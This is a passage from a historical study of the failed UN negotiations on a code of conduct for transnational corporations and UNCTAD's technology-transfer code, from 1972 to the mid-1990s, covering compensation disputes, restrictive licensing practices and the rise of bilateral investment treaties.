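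They also disagreed about who would settle disputes. The version closest to the Charter again left the amount of compensation to the nationalising state's courts, which would also decide whether a nationalisation had happened. That question matters when a government leaves a company its title to a mine but taxes away all the profit. The Western wording expressly covered such "indirect" taking. For disputes in general, Western delegates wanted governments to honour procedures they had already agreed to, including arbitration. If the mining contract contained an arbitration clause, private arbitrators, perhaps in another country, would set the compensation. Under the rival text, the host country's courts would hear every dispute that the parties could not settle amicably.

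One compromise version sent the case to national courts unless both parties agreed otherwise, but left it unclear whether an old contract clause counted as agreement. One of the compromise versions on compensation combined "appropriate" compensation under national law with any "international obligations" the states concerned had freely undertaken. Under that wording, the mine's owner could insist on $200 million only if its home country had a treaty with the host country that promised market value.

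One dispute over jurisdiction concerned governments more than firms. A home government might order a parent company to stop its foreign subsidiary from selling to a country under embargo, while the host government ordered the subsidiary to deliver. Delegates agreed that states should look for mutually acceptable ways to resolve such conflicts, but they could not agree on whether states should use "moderation and restraint" in claiming jurisdiction.

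### Interference in politics

ITT's conduct in Chile had prompted the UN's work on transnational corporations, but by 1983 governments had still not agreed on a rule against such conduct. They accepted that firms should not engage in political activity that a host country's laws and established policies did not permit. They disagreed over a more general paragraph, which said that corporations should not interfere "[illegally] in the internal [political] affairs" of host countries, with the disputed words in brackets.

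Keeping the first bracketed word would let a firm do anything the law allowed, which might be a great deal in a country with weak laws. If negotiators removed it, a government could object to ordinary lobbying over a tariff. Other brackets dealt with whether the activities had to be "subversive" or "illicit". None of the negotiators defended what ITT had done, but they struggled to find words that would condemn it without letting every host government silence foreign companies.

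Delegates also disagreed about South Africa. One version of the relevant paragraph instructed companies to leave Namibia immediately, because South Africa occupied it illegally, and to reduce their business in South Africa itself. Western delegations wanted instead to ask companies to obey national laws that carried out Security Council decisions and to work against racial discrimination from within. In May 1983 a working group produced a common text, which many delegations supported on the condition that it kept its heading, which included the phrase "racist minority regimes". Others replied that nobody had discussed the headings yet.

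### State-owned firms

The socialist countries' demand that the code exclude their state enterprises became one of the longest disputes in the negotiations. Western delegates wanted the definition to cover enterprises "of public, private or mixed ownership". The rival definition was almost identical but omitted those words. At Manila, a few delegations maintained that their enterprises' foreign operations could not harm the world economy, in theory or in practice. *Multinationals* (1982), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, attributes to Moscow the further argument that the code would not apply in the Soviet Union because foreign corporations did not operate there.

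The blocs were less united than they appeared on whether the code should cover state-owned firms. A former Yugoslav representative told Sauvant that France and Italy had hesitated at first to include these firms, because they had important ones of their own. American negotiators at Manila noticed that some developing countries opposed the Soviet position that state-owned firms should be exempt. Developing countries had little to gain from the exemption, since a Soviet state company could also mistreat them, but they needed the socialist countries' support on everything else. Sauvant sees signs that the socialist countries would eventually have accepted a definition that covered their firms without naming them. The United States objected to the exemption on principle, but the issue was also useful to it, because the exemption made the code look like rules for Western companies alone.

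### "Shall" and "should"

Most of the conduct paragraphs gave both "should" and "shall" as alternatives, because governments had not decided whether the code would be a recommendation, which would use "should", or a binding treaty, which would use "shall". The treatment paragraphs mostly used "should" alone. This matched the Group of 77's preference for binding rules for firms and softer ones for governments.

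Western governments had made clear before the drafting began that they opposed binding rules. At an ILO conference in 1976, a union proposal for a binding convention on multinational companies "went down in flames", in the words of Kari Tapiola. A binding code would also have been awkward to enforce. *Multinationals* cites the argument that the United States would have needed special legislation before its federal courts could judge American companies' conduct abroad.

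By the early 1980s most negotiators privately expected a voluntary code, according to Sauvant. Timothy Stanley, the president of an American business research body, suspected that the developing countries in the Group of 77 would accept one in return for stronger content. If so, it made sense for them to wait, because they could make this concession only once. The concession was worth less to American officials than it seemed, because they worried that lawyers might use even a voluntary code against companies in American courts.

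### The fear of a tribunal

The early OECD cases had shown that a voluntary code depends on follow-up. Delegates agreed that the Commission on Transnational Corporations would oversee the code and, two to three years after its adoption, make a first assessment of how governments were applying it. They could not agree on what the Commission should do about individual cases.

The draft's proposal was mild. The Commission could clarify what a provision meant in light of an actual situation that governments had already discussed with each other, but it could not draw conclusions about the conduct of anyone involved. This was close to the procedure the Western countries had accepted at the OECD, yet an alternative text in brackets read "To be deleted". A sentence that would have let unions, businesses and consumer groups express views through the organisations represented in the Commission was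 also in brackets.

Sauvant explains that Western governments feared the Commission might begin with clarifications, gradually acquire the powers of a court and eventually judge their companies. They had little to fear from the OECD committee because they controlled it, but in the UN Commission they would have faced a majority of developing and socialist countries, whose speeches about transnational corporations they had been hearing since 1975. The fear was probably exaggerated, since the draft expressly ruled out findings against individual firms. But procedures can change, and the OECD's grew stronger with every major revision.

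Developing countries also worried about a strong body, because it could have examined how they treated investors. Each side wanted effective supervision of the other's duties but not of its own, and a single body would have supervised both.

### The exchange at the centre of the code

Any agreement had to trade rules on firms' conduct for rules on host governments' conduct. Niklasson's group came to see that the talks could collapse if the code did not contain both. In Manila a few delegations still insisted that the code should not set parallel obligations for companies and governments, while others said they would judge it by how balanced it was.

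The exchange was difficult because each gain for one side made the code worse for the other. If the Western countries had won "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation and a right to arbitration, a developing country would have risked paying $200 million for a mine instead of $30 million, in return for a code that only advised companies. If the Group of 77 had won mandatory wording ("shall") and a strong complaints body, Western governments would have had to legislate against their own companies and defend them before a hostile majority. Both sides could still fall back on national law and bilateral treaties, which had weakened the bargain from the start. Weakening both halves of the code would have reduced these drawbacks, but it would also have left neither side much reason to want a code.

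The order of work made the problem worse. The group settled most of the rules on corporate conduct before it turned to how governments should treat corporations. By then the developing countries had much of what they could hope for, in wording not much stronger than the OECD's, and they had little more to gain by giving way on compensation or international law. But their gains were not secure. Delegates had approved every paragraph *ad referendum*, which meant that their governments could still reject it, and no paragraph was final until the whole code was agreed.

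The International Chamber of Commerce also considered five conditions necessary for a balanced code, according to *Multinationals*. None would have added a duty for private companies. The code had to be non-binding, cover state-owned firms and guarantee national treatment. Governments had to promise fair treatment under international law and their contracts, and to recognise the need to resolve conflicts of jurisdiction.

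The same paper reports that some Latin American governments thought their own laws already went further than any code could, and that India and several South-East Asian countries had growing multinationals of their own to protect. Its author opposed the code and had reason to exaggerate such doubts. The record of the UN Commission on Transnational Corporations gives the second claim some support. Delegates remarked in 1982 that a few companies from developing countries ranked among the world's largest. These countries were beginning to share the interests of home countries, which might in time have made the exchange easier, but in 1983 they still negotiated as part of the Group of 77.

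### The special session of 1983

The Council decided to finish the code at a special session of the Commission, open to all states. About eighty states attended the session, which met in New York for two weeks in March 1983 and two weeks in May. The Group of 77 brought its own complete draft, which Venezuela introduced.

At the end of the March meetings, the chairman, Sergio González Gálvez of Mexico, and the rapporteur, Raouf Saad of Egypt, offered a package of compromises on definitions and treatment. The full text is in the UN Commission on Transnational Corporations' *Report on the Special Session* (1983). They proposed that firms receive "fair and equitable treatment", but named no law by which to judge it. National treatment would apply in similar circumstances, with wide exceptions for vital national interests and for developing countries' declared objectives. The code would cover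 all enterprises that fitted the definition, "regardless of their ownership". A separate sentence would apply the principle that states fulfil their international obligations in good faith.

On nationalisation, the two men suggested that states pay compensation "in accordance with the applicable legal rules". The wording was ingenious because each side could read its own rules into it, but the owner of the mine in the example could not have known from it whether to expect $30 million or $200 million. The package also sent disputes to national courts unless both parties agreed on another procedure, so in many cases a judge in the nationalising country would have decided which rules applied. A Western government could reasonably conclude that the ambiguity favoured the host country.

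There was still much optimism. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, told the delegates on 17 March that "a code of conduct is now within our grasp". He particularly praised their progress on the definition.

When the delegates returned in May, many said they could accept the package as it stood, but only if everyone else did. Others saw it only as a basis for negotiation and wanted considerable changes. They are not named in the Commission's record, but their chief complaint was the Western one, that the text did not clearly cover enterprises from all countries. The package applied to any enterprise with certain characteristics, so a socialist government could still have argued that its own enterprises lacked them. The delegates consulted informally but reached no conclusion.

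The negotiators agreed on further paragraphs about development goals, ownership and control, the balance of payments and competition, all of which concerned the conduct of firms. The session closed on 21 May without settling any of the disputed paragraphs on the treatment of firms. Further special sessions followed until 1990, but according to the Sauvant study, the Commission never got further in formal agreement than the 1983 text.

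## Negotiating the code on technology transfer, 1972 to 1985

The technology code covered a narrower subject than the code on transnational corporations, and governments came much closer to finishing it. By 1985 they had settled most of its nine chapters, including provisions on training and spare parts. The talks then broke down over a paragraph about licences between firms under common control, such as a parent company and its subsidiary.

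### Contracts and prices in the Andean countries

The developing countries had unusually detailed evidence for their complaints. Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru had formed a regional market, the Andean Pact, and between 1968 and 1971 researchers there studied the contracts under which local factories used foreign technology. The Pact's executive body, the Junta del Acuerdo de Cartagena, summarised the results for the Santiago conference in *Policies relating to technology of the countries of the Andean Pact* (1971).

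The researchers analysed 451 contracts. In Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, 200 of the 247 contracts with information about exports, or 81 per cent, prohibited the buyer from exporting at all. In Chile, 117 of 162 did so, or 72 per cent. More than two-thirds of the contracts in the first four countries also required the buyer to purchase machinery or ingredients from the technology supplier. The buyer's size made little difference to the terms. The export bans were a particular problem because the five governments were trying to increase trade with each other.

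The Junta attributed these terms to the costs each side faced. Licensing a technology to one more buyer costs the company that has it almost nothing, or tens of thousands of dollars if the technology needs adapting. The buyer might have to spend millions to develop an alternative. Any price between those amounts could suit both, so the party with more bargaining power largely sets the price. The buyer also has trouble judging know-how before paying for it, because a full description would give the know-how away.

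Transfer prices are the prices that related parties charge each other. A parent company that sells ingredients to its own subsidiary above the world price moves profit out of the host country without declaring it as a dividend or a royalty, the regular fee for using a technology. The economist Constantine Vaitsos studied this in Colombia. He and other researchers measured "overpricing" as the percentage by which the import price exceeded the price in other markets. In a sample from the Colombian drug industry, overpricing averaged 155 per cent for foreign-owned subsidiaries and 19 per cent for Colombian firms. At those rates, an ingredient that cost $100 elsewhere would have cost a subsidiary $255 and a local firm $119. The subsidiaries' excess payments were six times their royalties and twenty-four times their declared profits.

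Drugs were an extreme case. Overpricing by foreign subsidiaries averaged 40 per cent in the Colombian rubber industry and between 20 and 25 per cent in small samples from the chemical industry. The Junta also conceded that the method worked for standard goods but meant little for specialised ones, which have no obvious world price. The gap between foreign-owned and local firms is harder to dismiss because the same method produced both figures, although the two groups may not have bought the same ingredients. The preface to *Multinationals Beyond the Market*, a book that grew out of two conferences on transfer pricing, acknowledges the influence of Vaitsos's work.

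Some governments had already begun to screen contracts. By June 1971 a Colombian government committee had reviewed 395 contracts, rejected 61 and approved the rest after negotiation. It cut royalties by about 40 per cent, or $8 million a year. In late 1970 and early 1971 it also removed every export ban and 90 per cent of the clauses that tied buyers to one source of supplies. The Junta del Acuerdo de Cartagena admitted that some local firms and their suppliers kept the old terms as unwritten "gentlemen's agreements". Striking a clause from a subsidiary's contract might achieve even less, because the parent company, as owner, could still order the subsidiary to follow it.

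The Andean governments extended this screening to the whole region through the Andean Community's *Decision No. 24* (1970), which came into force on 30 June 1971. Every technology contract now needed official approval, which governments were to refuse if the contract fixed the buyer's resale prices, barred it from using competing technologies or made it hand over its improvements. They could accept export bans only in exceptional cases, and never for trade within the region. A subsidiary could not pay royalties to its parent, and disputes had to stay in national courts. A British telegram in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Andean group in Latin America* (1970) reported that the Decision would also require existing foreign firms to sell 51 per cent of their shares to national investors, within 15 years in Chile, Colombia and Peru and within 20 in the other two countries.

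Other countries also passed screening laws. By the late 1980s about 40 countries registered technology contracts, according to *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (Correa, Davidow and colleagues, 1988), a collection of papers by six experts whom UNCTAD consulted. A country that screened contracts on its own still risked losing suppliers to a more lenient neighbour, and an international standard would have reduced that risk. The Junta also argued that many of the clauses would have broken antitrust law, the law against restricting competition, in the suppliers' own countries, but that those laws generally did not protect buyers abroad.

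### From the Pugwash draft to the UN conference

At Santiago in 1972, governments passed a resolution that encouraged developing countries to register and negotiate technology contracts and asked rich countries to help identify restrictive practices. Geoffrey Oldham, quoted by the STEPS Centre, recalled that talks on a code then reached an impasse, partly because the Group of 77 wanted a mandatory code and Group B wanted a voluntary one, if any. The Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists best known for its work on nuclear disarmament, tried to help by writing a draft and sending it to UNCTAD's staff.

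There was reason to doubt that the Pugwash draft was neutral. Miguel Wionczek, an official of Mexico's science council, chaired the group of experts that met in Geneva in 1974. A year later he was the developing countries' spokesman in the UNCTAD talks, according to the biographical note to Wionczek (1976), in *Transferencia de Tecnología*. In *United Nations International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology*, a critical American outline of the negotiations, Blair attributed the whole project to pressure from certain economists in developing countries, with encouragement from UNCTAD's technology committee.

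Government experts from 43 countries met in Geneva in May 1975 but could not agree even on an outline. The meeting's report, UNCTAD (1975), had two rival outlines attached, and the socialist countries contributed a separate statement. The experts continued their work until 1978, when UNCTAD convened a full conference from 16 October to 10 November. The conference held five more sessions, the last in May and June 1985.

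Governments made most of their progress before the third session ended on 6 May 1980. The text from that date, UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1980), has long passages without any brackets. Developing countries wanted wide discretion, and in the same draft they and the socialist countries proposed that a buyer's government should be able to permit any of the restrictive practices in the public interest. *International Technology Transfer* (Blair, 1981) noted that supporters expected a code to increase the flow of technology markedly. Suppliers had reason to doubt this, because much of the draft limited the terms on which they could sell.

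### The nine chapters

The last full version of the code is UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985). Chapter 1 defined technology transfer as the transfer of systematic knowledge for making a product, applying a process or providing a service, which excluded the mere sale of goods. Chapter 2 set out objectives and principles, and Chapter 3 listed what governments could regulate, including prices, royalties sent abroad and the approval of contracts. The draft thus accepted much of what the Andean countries were already doing. In return, governments were to apply their rules fairly, publish them and keep them "consistent with their international obligations". Negotiators of the corporate code were still arguing about almost the same phrase, which in that code affected compensation for nationalised property, where far more money was at stake.

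Chapter 5, on the duties of buyers and sellers, shows how the two sides could compromise. In 1980 the Group of 77 wanted suppliers to charge no more than was usual for similar technology, and to guarantee that the technology would achieve a predetermined result. By 1985 the price only had to be "fair and reasonable", and suppliers had to guarantee only the level of performance they had agreed to. Buyers still gained a lot. For example, suppliers were to disclose any serious health, safety or environmental risks they knew of.

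Under Chapter 6, rich countries were to give poor ones special treatment. Rich countries' governments would provide the "freest and fullest possible access" to technologies whose transfer was not subject to private decisions. For privately controlled technologies, they would only make access easier "to the extent practicable". Companies owned most of the industrial technology on the market, so the stronger promise covered the smaller share of it. Chapter 7 covered cooperation between governments. Chapter 8 provided for a supervisory body within UNCTAD that could not judge individual governments or firms. Governments had placed the same limit on the body supervising the Set, UNCTAD's rules on competition.

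By 1985, negotiators had agreed on almost all the wording of chapters 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned chapter 4, on restrictive practices, and chapter 9, on applicable law and the settlement of disputes.

### Legal status and applicable law

The Group of 77 had argued that the code would be effective only if it was binding, while Group B wanted guidelines. In 1985 the president of the conference, M. Pravda of Czechoslovakia, proposed a code of "universally acceptable recommendations", with a review conference after five years that could reconsider its legal nature. Stanislaw Soltysinski, a Polish legal scholar and one of the six experts, wrote in the collection by Correa and colleagues that the developing countries had by then accepted a basically voluntary code. They had not formally withdrawn their text, but the dispute over whether the code should be binding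 no longer prevented agreement.

The argument over chapter 9 had narrowed too. Developing countries had wanted the buyer's national law to govern every technology contract and the buyer's national courts to hear disputes. Western countries wanted companies to be free to choose the law and to use arbitration. Pravda's text let companies choose, but their choice would not override national rules "which cannot be derogated from by contract". Suppose the parties choose Swiss law and agree that the buyer must give the seller any improvements it makes to the technology. If the buyer's country forbids such clauses whatever the contract says, Swiss law would govern the rest of the contract but would not make that clause valid.

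Soltysinski thought this was a sham compromise. Developing countries might fear that it obliged them to keep their mandatory rules to a minimum, while Western countries might fear that it allowed almost every term of a contract to be subject to such rules. He suggested that governments not apply these rules to purely commercial terms, and that they apply the buyer's law whenever the parties had not chosen another.

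### The fourteen practices

Chapter 4 of the draft code listed the contract terms and arrangements that firms should avoid. By 1985 negotiators had agreed on the subjects of fourteen of these and on most of the wording.

| No. | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant-back | The buyer must give the supplier its improvements |
| 2 | Challenges to validity | The buyer may not contest the supplier's patents |
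| 3 | Exclusive dealing | The buyer may not deal in competing technologies or products |
| 4 | Restrictions on research | The buyer may not do research to adapt the technology or develop new products |
| 5 | Use of personnel | The buyer must employ the supplier's choice of staff for longer than necessary |
| 6 | Price fixing | The supplier sets the prices of the buyer's products |
| 7 | Restrictions on adaptations | The buyer may not alter the technology to suit local conditions |
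| 8 | Exclusive sales | The buyer must give the supplier or its agent the sole right to sell the product |
| 9 | Tying | The buyer must take other goods, services or technology as well |
| 10 | Export restrictions | The buyer may not export, or may export only within limits |
| 11 | Patent pools | Suppliers exchange patents and limit other firms' access to them |
| 12 | Restrictions on publicity | The supplier controls the buyer's advertising |
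| 13 | Payments for expired rights | The buyer must keep paying for patents that have expired or proved invalid |
| 14 | Restrictions after the contract | The buyer may not use the technology once the contract has ended |

A grant-back clause, which requires a licensee to pass its improvements to the technology's supplier, matters most when the supplier gets them exclusively and without paying. Suppose a paint maker finds a way to make a licensed process use less fuel. Under such a clause, it must give the discovery to the supplier alone and receives nothing for it. The supplier can then license the improved process to the paint maker's competitors, so the paint maker has little reason to do research. Negotiators disagreed over the word "or" in the code's provision on grant-backs. The Group of 77 wanted to condemn grant-backs that were exclusive "or" unpaid. Without "or", the provision seemed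 to cover only those that were both.

A tying clause might make the same paint maker buy its pigments from the supplier, which could then charge a modest royalty and make its profit on the pigments. Chapter 4 allowed tying in some cases, such as when the supplier needed to protect the quality of goods sold under its own trade mark. A restriction on research could stop the paint maker from working out how to use a local mineral instead of an imported pigment. The text contained no specific exception for research restrictions, but Western and socialist delegates wanted to condemn only restrictions that were "unreasonable".

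Export bans had been among the most common clauses in the Andean contracts. Pravda's text allowed export restrictions that protected legitimate interests, for example where the goods would infringe a patent in the importing country or where another firm had an exclusive licence there. A total ban on exports would usually have gone beyond what the text allowed. An earlier Western version had also allowed restrictions where the know-how was still confidential, which could have covered a large share of contracts.

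The blocs disagreed less about the list than their speeches might suggest. Davidow, an American antitrust lawyer, wrote that most of the practices in the early drafts came from Mexican and Brazilian regulations, which American and European antitrust decisions had influenced. The Group of 77 had wanted six more practices on the list, including limits on production and compulsory use of the supplier's trade mark. Pravda proposed leaving these to the review conference.

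### Two tests of harm

The code would not treat any of the fourteen practices as wrong in every case, so negotiators had to define in the opening paragraphs of chapter 4 when firms should avoid them. Western countries proposed a competition test, based on whether a practice harms competition in the market concerned. Developing countries wanted a development test, based on harm to the economic and technological development of the buyer's country.

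Suppose the paint maker's licence forbids it to export. If six other companies already sell similar paint in the neighbouring countries, one more would hardly affect prices, so the ban passes the competition test. But it fails the development test, because the paint maker's country loses the exports and the firm loses the chance to learn to sell abroad. If the technology supplier is the only seller in those countries, the ban fails both tests.

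Each side was defending its own laws. Most Western countries had antitrust laws, which generally treated licensing as useful even though every licence restricts the buyer to some degree. According to Davidow, only Japan and Spain among them usually regulated technology contracts as part of foreign investment. Most developing countries had no antitrust law or had seldom applied it to licences. They screened contracts to strengthen local buyers and promote exports, and many of those contracts would have passed a competition test.

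Carlos Correa, an Argentine official, conceded that the competition test had the advantage of precedents and court decisions. The meaning of the development test depended on each country's idea of development, so a supplier could not easily know in advance which clauses were safe. The competition test also varied. Luiz Olavo Baptista, a Brazilian lawyer, pointed out that European courts looked for abuse of a dominant position, which was closer to the developing countries' approach than American practice was.

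One attempt to avoid the choice was to condemn practices that adversely affected "the international transfer of technology". All the groups could accept this phrase, perhaps because it settled little. As Davidow objected, a technology can be transferred successfully under a contract that bans exports. The harm comes afterwards, when the buyer cannot sell abroad.

### Parents and subsidiaries

The choice of test also affected which companies the chapter would cover. A parent and its subsidiary do not normally compete, so an agreement between them seldom fails a competition test. It could still fail a development test, because barring a factory from exporting has the same effect on the host country whether the factory belongs to the supplier or to a local family.

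Western governments also had a practical argument. A car company may build engines in one country and gearboxes in another, and tell each factory where to sell. This ordinary management could look like restrictive practices if it appeared in contracts. Davidow argued that judging a company's orders to its own subsidiary amounts to regulating foreign investment, for which the only agreed standard was the host country's interest. He suggested moving the question to the corporate code, but that would hardly have helped, since the talks on that code were stuck on how host governments should treat foreign firms.

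An exemption would have removed much of the code's value for developing countries. They got much of their foreign technology through subsidiaries, and the Colombian drug figures suggested that overpricing was worst among subsidiaries. A subsidiary had no reason to bargain with its parent on the host country's behalf, so the government had to.

Baptista complained that some states treated a subsidiary as a separate company on one question and as part of its parent on another. Both Western countries and the Group of 77 did this. In chapter 1, Western countries wanted the code to cover only technology that crossed a border, which would have excluded a deal in which a subsidiary in Peru passed its parent's technology on to a Peruvian firm. In chapter 4, however, they treated the subsidiary as part of its parent. The Group of 77 did the reverse. In chapter 1 it emphasised the subsidiary's foreign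 owner so that the code would cover the deal in Peru, but in chapter 4 it wanted to judge the subsidiary's own contract much as it would judge a local buyer's.

The sixth session opened on 13 May 1985. Four days later, Group B proposed to settle the question of related firms by referring to the Set, which already contained a compromise on it. The Group of 77 wanted to ask whether a practice between related parties was consistent with the laws and development policies of the buyer's country. The chairman of the working group suggested leaving the issue out of the code, because he thought any wording would favour one side. Pravda then proposed only that practices between related parties "be considered in the light of their special relationship".

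### The text of 31 May 1985

Delegates developed Pravda's proposal into a final version of four paragraphs. Under paragraph 4.1, firms should avoid the listed practices when, in the individual case, "they are unduly restrictive, adversely affecting the international transfer of technology". In a United Nations paper, UNCTAD's staff found broad agreement on the substance of this paragraph.

Paragraph 4.2 combined the two tests. The judgement would take account of all relevant circumstances and depend on whether the practice harmed the development of the buyer's country "and" competition in the relevant market. The only bracketed wording was the choice between "on competition" and "the competitive situation". The word "and" mattered more because, read literally, it required both kinds of harm, so fewer practices would have been condemned than under either test alone.

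Paragraph 4.3 covered practices between related parties. Some countries wanted these practices to "be considered appropriate" in light of the parties' special relationship, without conditions. Others preferred that they "not be considered inappropriate", provided they complied "with national laws and declared development policies". A footnote contained a narrower condition, that the practices not be contrary to national laws and regulations. Under paragraph 4.4, nothing in the chapter would supersede national or regional law.

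To illustrate the difference, suppose a parent company licenses a process to its subsidiary in a developing country. The contract bans all exports and requires the subsidiary to grant every improvement back to the parent alone, free of charge. The host country's law forbids free grant-backs. No law forbids export bans, but the government's published development plan calls for more manufactured exports.

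If practices between related parties are deemed "appropriate", both clauses are acceptable under the code, regardless of any harm they do. The grant-back is still illegal in the host country, because paragraph 4.4 preserves national law. The government could strike out the grant-back, but the company could reply that it was acceptable under an international code.

Under the condition about laws and development policies, neither clause is protected, because the grant-back breaks the law and the export ban conflicts with the plan. The draft did not specify what would happen next, but presumably paragraphs 4.1 and 4.2 would then apply as they did to other firms. Under the footnote's narrower condition, only the export ban is protected, because it conflicts with a plan, not a law. If the host country had neither the law nor the plan, all three versions would protect both clauses.

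If the licensee is instead an independent local firm, paragraph 4.3 does not apply, and both clauses are on the list. If the supplier is the only seller in the neighbouring countries, the export ban harms both development and competition, and the parties should avoid it. If several others sell there, a literal reading of "and" would allow the ban despite the lost exports. The free grant-back discourages local research, and also harms competition if the licensee could otherwise sell the improved process itself. The grant-back is illegal under national law in any case.

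The last point troubled Soltysinski because, if national law always prevailed, a country could keep its existing rules or even pass new ones that contradicted the code. Western governments might welcome this too, since their antitrust laws seldom restrained what their companies did abroad. He called the conditional version of paragraph 4.3 a "rhetorical compromise" because related parties would be judged by the host country's laws and policies, as the Group of 77 had wanted from the start. He thought a real compromise required governments to agree first on how they would change their laws.

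### The final night

The negotiators turned to related parties on Thursday 30 May and worked through the night. They came up with the conditional version, under which the practices would not be inappropriate if they complied with national laws and declared policies. They tried again all day Friday and through a second night, then gave up at 4 a.m. on Saturday. In *United Nations*, a dispatch from Geneva that day, Raghavan (1985) explained that delegates had concentrated on this issue because they expected the others to be easier once they had solved it.

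Group of 77 sources told Raghavan that Western "hard-liners", namely the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, had rejected any wording that would in effect make transnational corporations obey the buyer country's laws. This is one side's account, and the dispatch includes no reply from the three governments. The United Nations paper describes the same disagreement but does not name the countries.

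The sources also oversimplify the Western objection. According to the same paper, all delegations broadly accepted paragraph 4.4, which left national law in force. Western delegations probably objected to making what the code itself allowed depend on that law, and even more on "declared development policies", which a government could change by issuing a new plan. Even so, the Western version gave related parties a wider exemption than Group B had once requested. Group B's earlier text had excluded abuse of a dominant market position from the exemption, but the unconditional version of 31 May did not.

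The sixth session ended on 5 June without an agreement. One participant told Raghavan that each country would have to take its own measures, and that the corporations might one day want an international code if national laws began to conflict. The clause that caused the breakdown would have been among the hardest to enforce because, as the Colombian committee's experience suggested, a parent company does not need a contract to stop a factory it owns from exporting.

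### The experts' attempt of 1987

Five of the six experts met in Geneva from 24 to 28 August 1987 to look for a way to reach agreement. They recommended a competition test for chapter 4 and concluded that it could not logically apply to firms under common control, although chapter 5 and national laws still would. They were thus advising negotiators to accept a position close to the Western one on the two main questions about restrictive practices. They also considered Pravda's text on applicable law good enough to adopt.

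Correa explained why developing countries might agree. Heavy debts and slow growth had weakened them so much that he thought it "completely unrealistic" to expect concessions from rich countries. A competition test would at least condemn some of the practices they objected to, and they could deal with the rest under national law. They would also keep the chapters that largely reflected their views. If they waited, he warned, the subject might move to trade negotiations, where they could lose what they had already gained.

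By then the Andean countries had given up the rules that had served as a model. In May 1987, three months before the experts met, they published more liberal rules for foreign investment and technology in the Andean Group's *Commission Decision 220 Replacing Decision 24* (1988).

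## How both negotiations ended, 1983 to 1995

The Andean countries' change of policy in 1987 was part of a wider shift. During the 1980s, many of the governments that had asked for the two codes began competing for the companies the codes were meant to control. Neither code came to a vote. The corporate code lapsed in stages between 1990 and 1993, and in 1995 the head of UNCTAD proposed suspending work on the technology code.

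### Debt and the competition for investment

In 1982 Mexico could no longer keep up the payments on its foreign debt. The crisis spread to other developing countries, and commercial banks largely stopped lending to them. The United Nations' *International framework for transnational corporations* (1992), a report by the Secretary-General, explains that the shortage of capital made these countries less inclined to object to foreign investors' terms. When a foreign company built a factory with its own money, the host government had no loan to repay. The crisis also made these countries less attractive to investors, who put most of their new money into rich countries, so governments had to try harder to attract investment.

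Developing countries had also lost much of the confidence they had in 1974. Producers of other raw materials had not managed to copy OPEC, and nationalisations had almost stopped. Peter Hansen, the last executive director of the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations, counted 83 nationalisations in 1975 and one in 1985 (Collins 1990, *Codifying Corporate Accountability*). By then many governments owned their mines and utilities, and some had found that owning them did not pay. Sauvant adds that developing countries had become better at regulating and bargaining with foreign firms, partly thanks to the Centre's advice. They therefore had less need for an international code.

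The governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan favoured free markets and disliked international guidelines for companies, even voluntary ones. Public criticism of transnational corporations had died down by the mid-1980s, so UN approval of their conduct was worth less to the firms and their home governments.

The socialist countries changed too. In the late 1980s several began to allow joint ventures with foreign companies, and their delegates attended the Commission on Transnational Corporations partly to learn what such companies could offer. When the Soviet bloc collapsed between 1989 and 1991, the Group of 77 lost its allies. Losing them may have harmed the group less than it seems. Guttorm Vik, the Norwegian negotiator, told Sauvant that the alliance had "annoyed the hell out of" the developed countries and strengthened the code's most determined opponents. The collapse also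 ended the long dispute over whether the code should cover state-owned firms.

### What investors gained from bilateral treaties

Meanwhile, Western governments were obtaining protection for their investors in separate deals with individual countries. There were 131 bilateral investment treaties by 1980. Sauvant gives 371 for the end of the 1980s and 1,862 for the end of the 1990s, using UNCTAD figures that exclude treaties no longer in effect in 2013.

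A typical treaty required each government to treat the other country's investors fairly, let them send their money home and compensate them for nationalised property. It usually also promised national treatment, though often with broad exceptions. Investors could increasingly enforce these promises themselves by taking the host government to binding international arbitration. The UN code would have given them only a recommendation and a Commission that could not judge individual cases. The treaties also placed no duties on investors, whereas more than half of the draft code covered firms' conduct.

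The owner of the nationalised copper mine in the earlier example might have received only $30 million from a national court. If the owner's home country had a treaty promising market value and arbitration, the owner could ask arbitrators outside the host country for the full $200 million. By the end of the 1990s governments widely accepted "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, the formula that the Group of 77 had resisted throughout the talks on the code.

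Even Latin American governments accepted arbitration, which they had refused under the Calvo doctrine. Bolivia did so in a treaty with West Germany in 1987, and Uruguay signed a similar treaty that year. Argentina and Venezuela followed in 1990, and Chile and Peru in 1991. Argentina, Chile and Peru also signed the convention that established the World Bank's arbitration centre in 1991.

Some governments thus conceded in bilateral treaties what they still refused in UN meetings, a contrast the United Nations noted in its 1992 report. Competition for investment probably explains part of this. A government that signs a treaty with Germany may hope to attract a German factory that would otherwise go to its neighbour, but it gains no such advantage from a code that covers its neighbour too. The treaties were also formally reciprocal, which may have made them easier to defend at home, although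 a country with no firms abroad got little from the other side's promises. Researchers still disagree about how much investment the treaties brought.

Western governments no longer had to accept rules for their companies in order to get rules for host governments.

### The corporate talks slow down, 1984 to 1989

The special session on the corporate code resumed in January and June 1984, and delegates repeated the positions they had taken in May 1983. The United Nations (1984) recorded that some could accept the package of compromises the chairman and rapporteur had proposed in 1983, while others called it only a good basis for negotiation. Outside the talks, the United States had announced in December 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which it accused of hostility to free markets and a free press. Martin (1984), in *Consumer and Corporate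 Codes Widen North-South Split*, described the corporate code as part of another "test of wills" between the Reagan administration and the UN.

The Commission's expert advisers, who did not represent governments, produced the best compromise of these years. They came from business, trade unions, non-governmental organisations and universities in Western, developing and socialist countries. They met on their own during the session of 17 to 21 June 1985, less than two weeks after the technology conference had broken up in Geneva. Assuming that the code would be voluntary, they agreed on wording for all the principal issues still in dispute.

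Sauvant takes this as evidence that people with very different interests could reach consensus, and it does suggest that the drafting problems could be solved. But the advisers had an easier task than the delegates, because none of them had to defend the text to a finance ministry or a parliament, or apply it to a real nationalisation. Delegates found the wording helpful but did not adopt it. In June 1985 the officers of the session also drafted compromises on several subjects, including fair treatment and jurisdiction. According to the report of the resumed session in January 1986, it would be "misleading to assume that a consensus was reached" on any of them.

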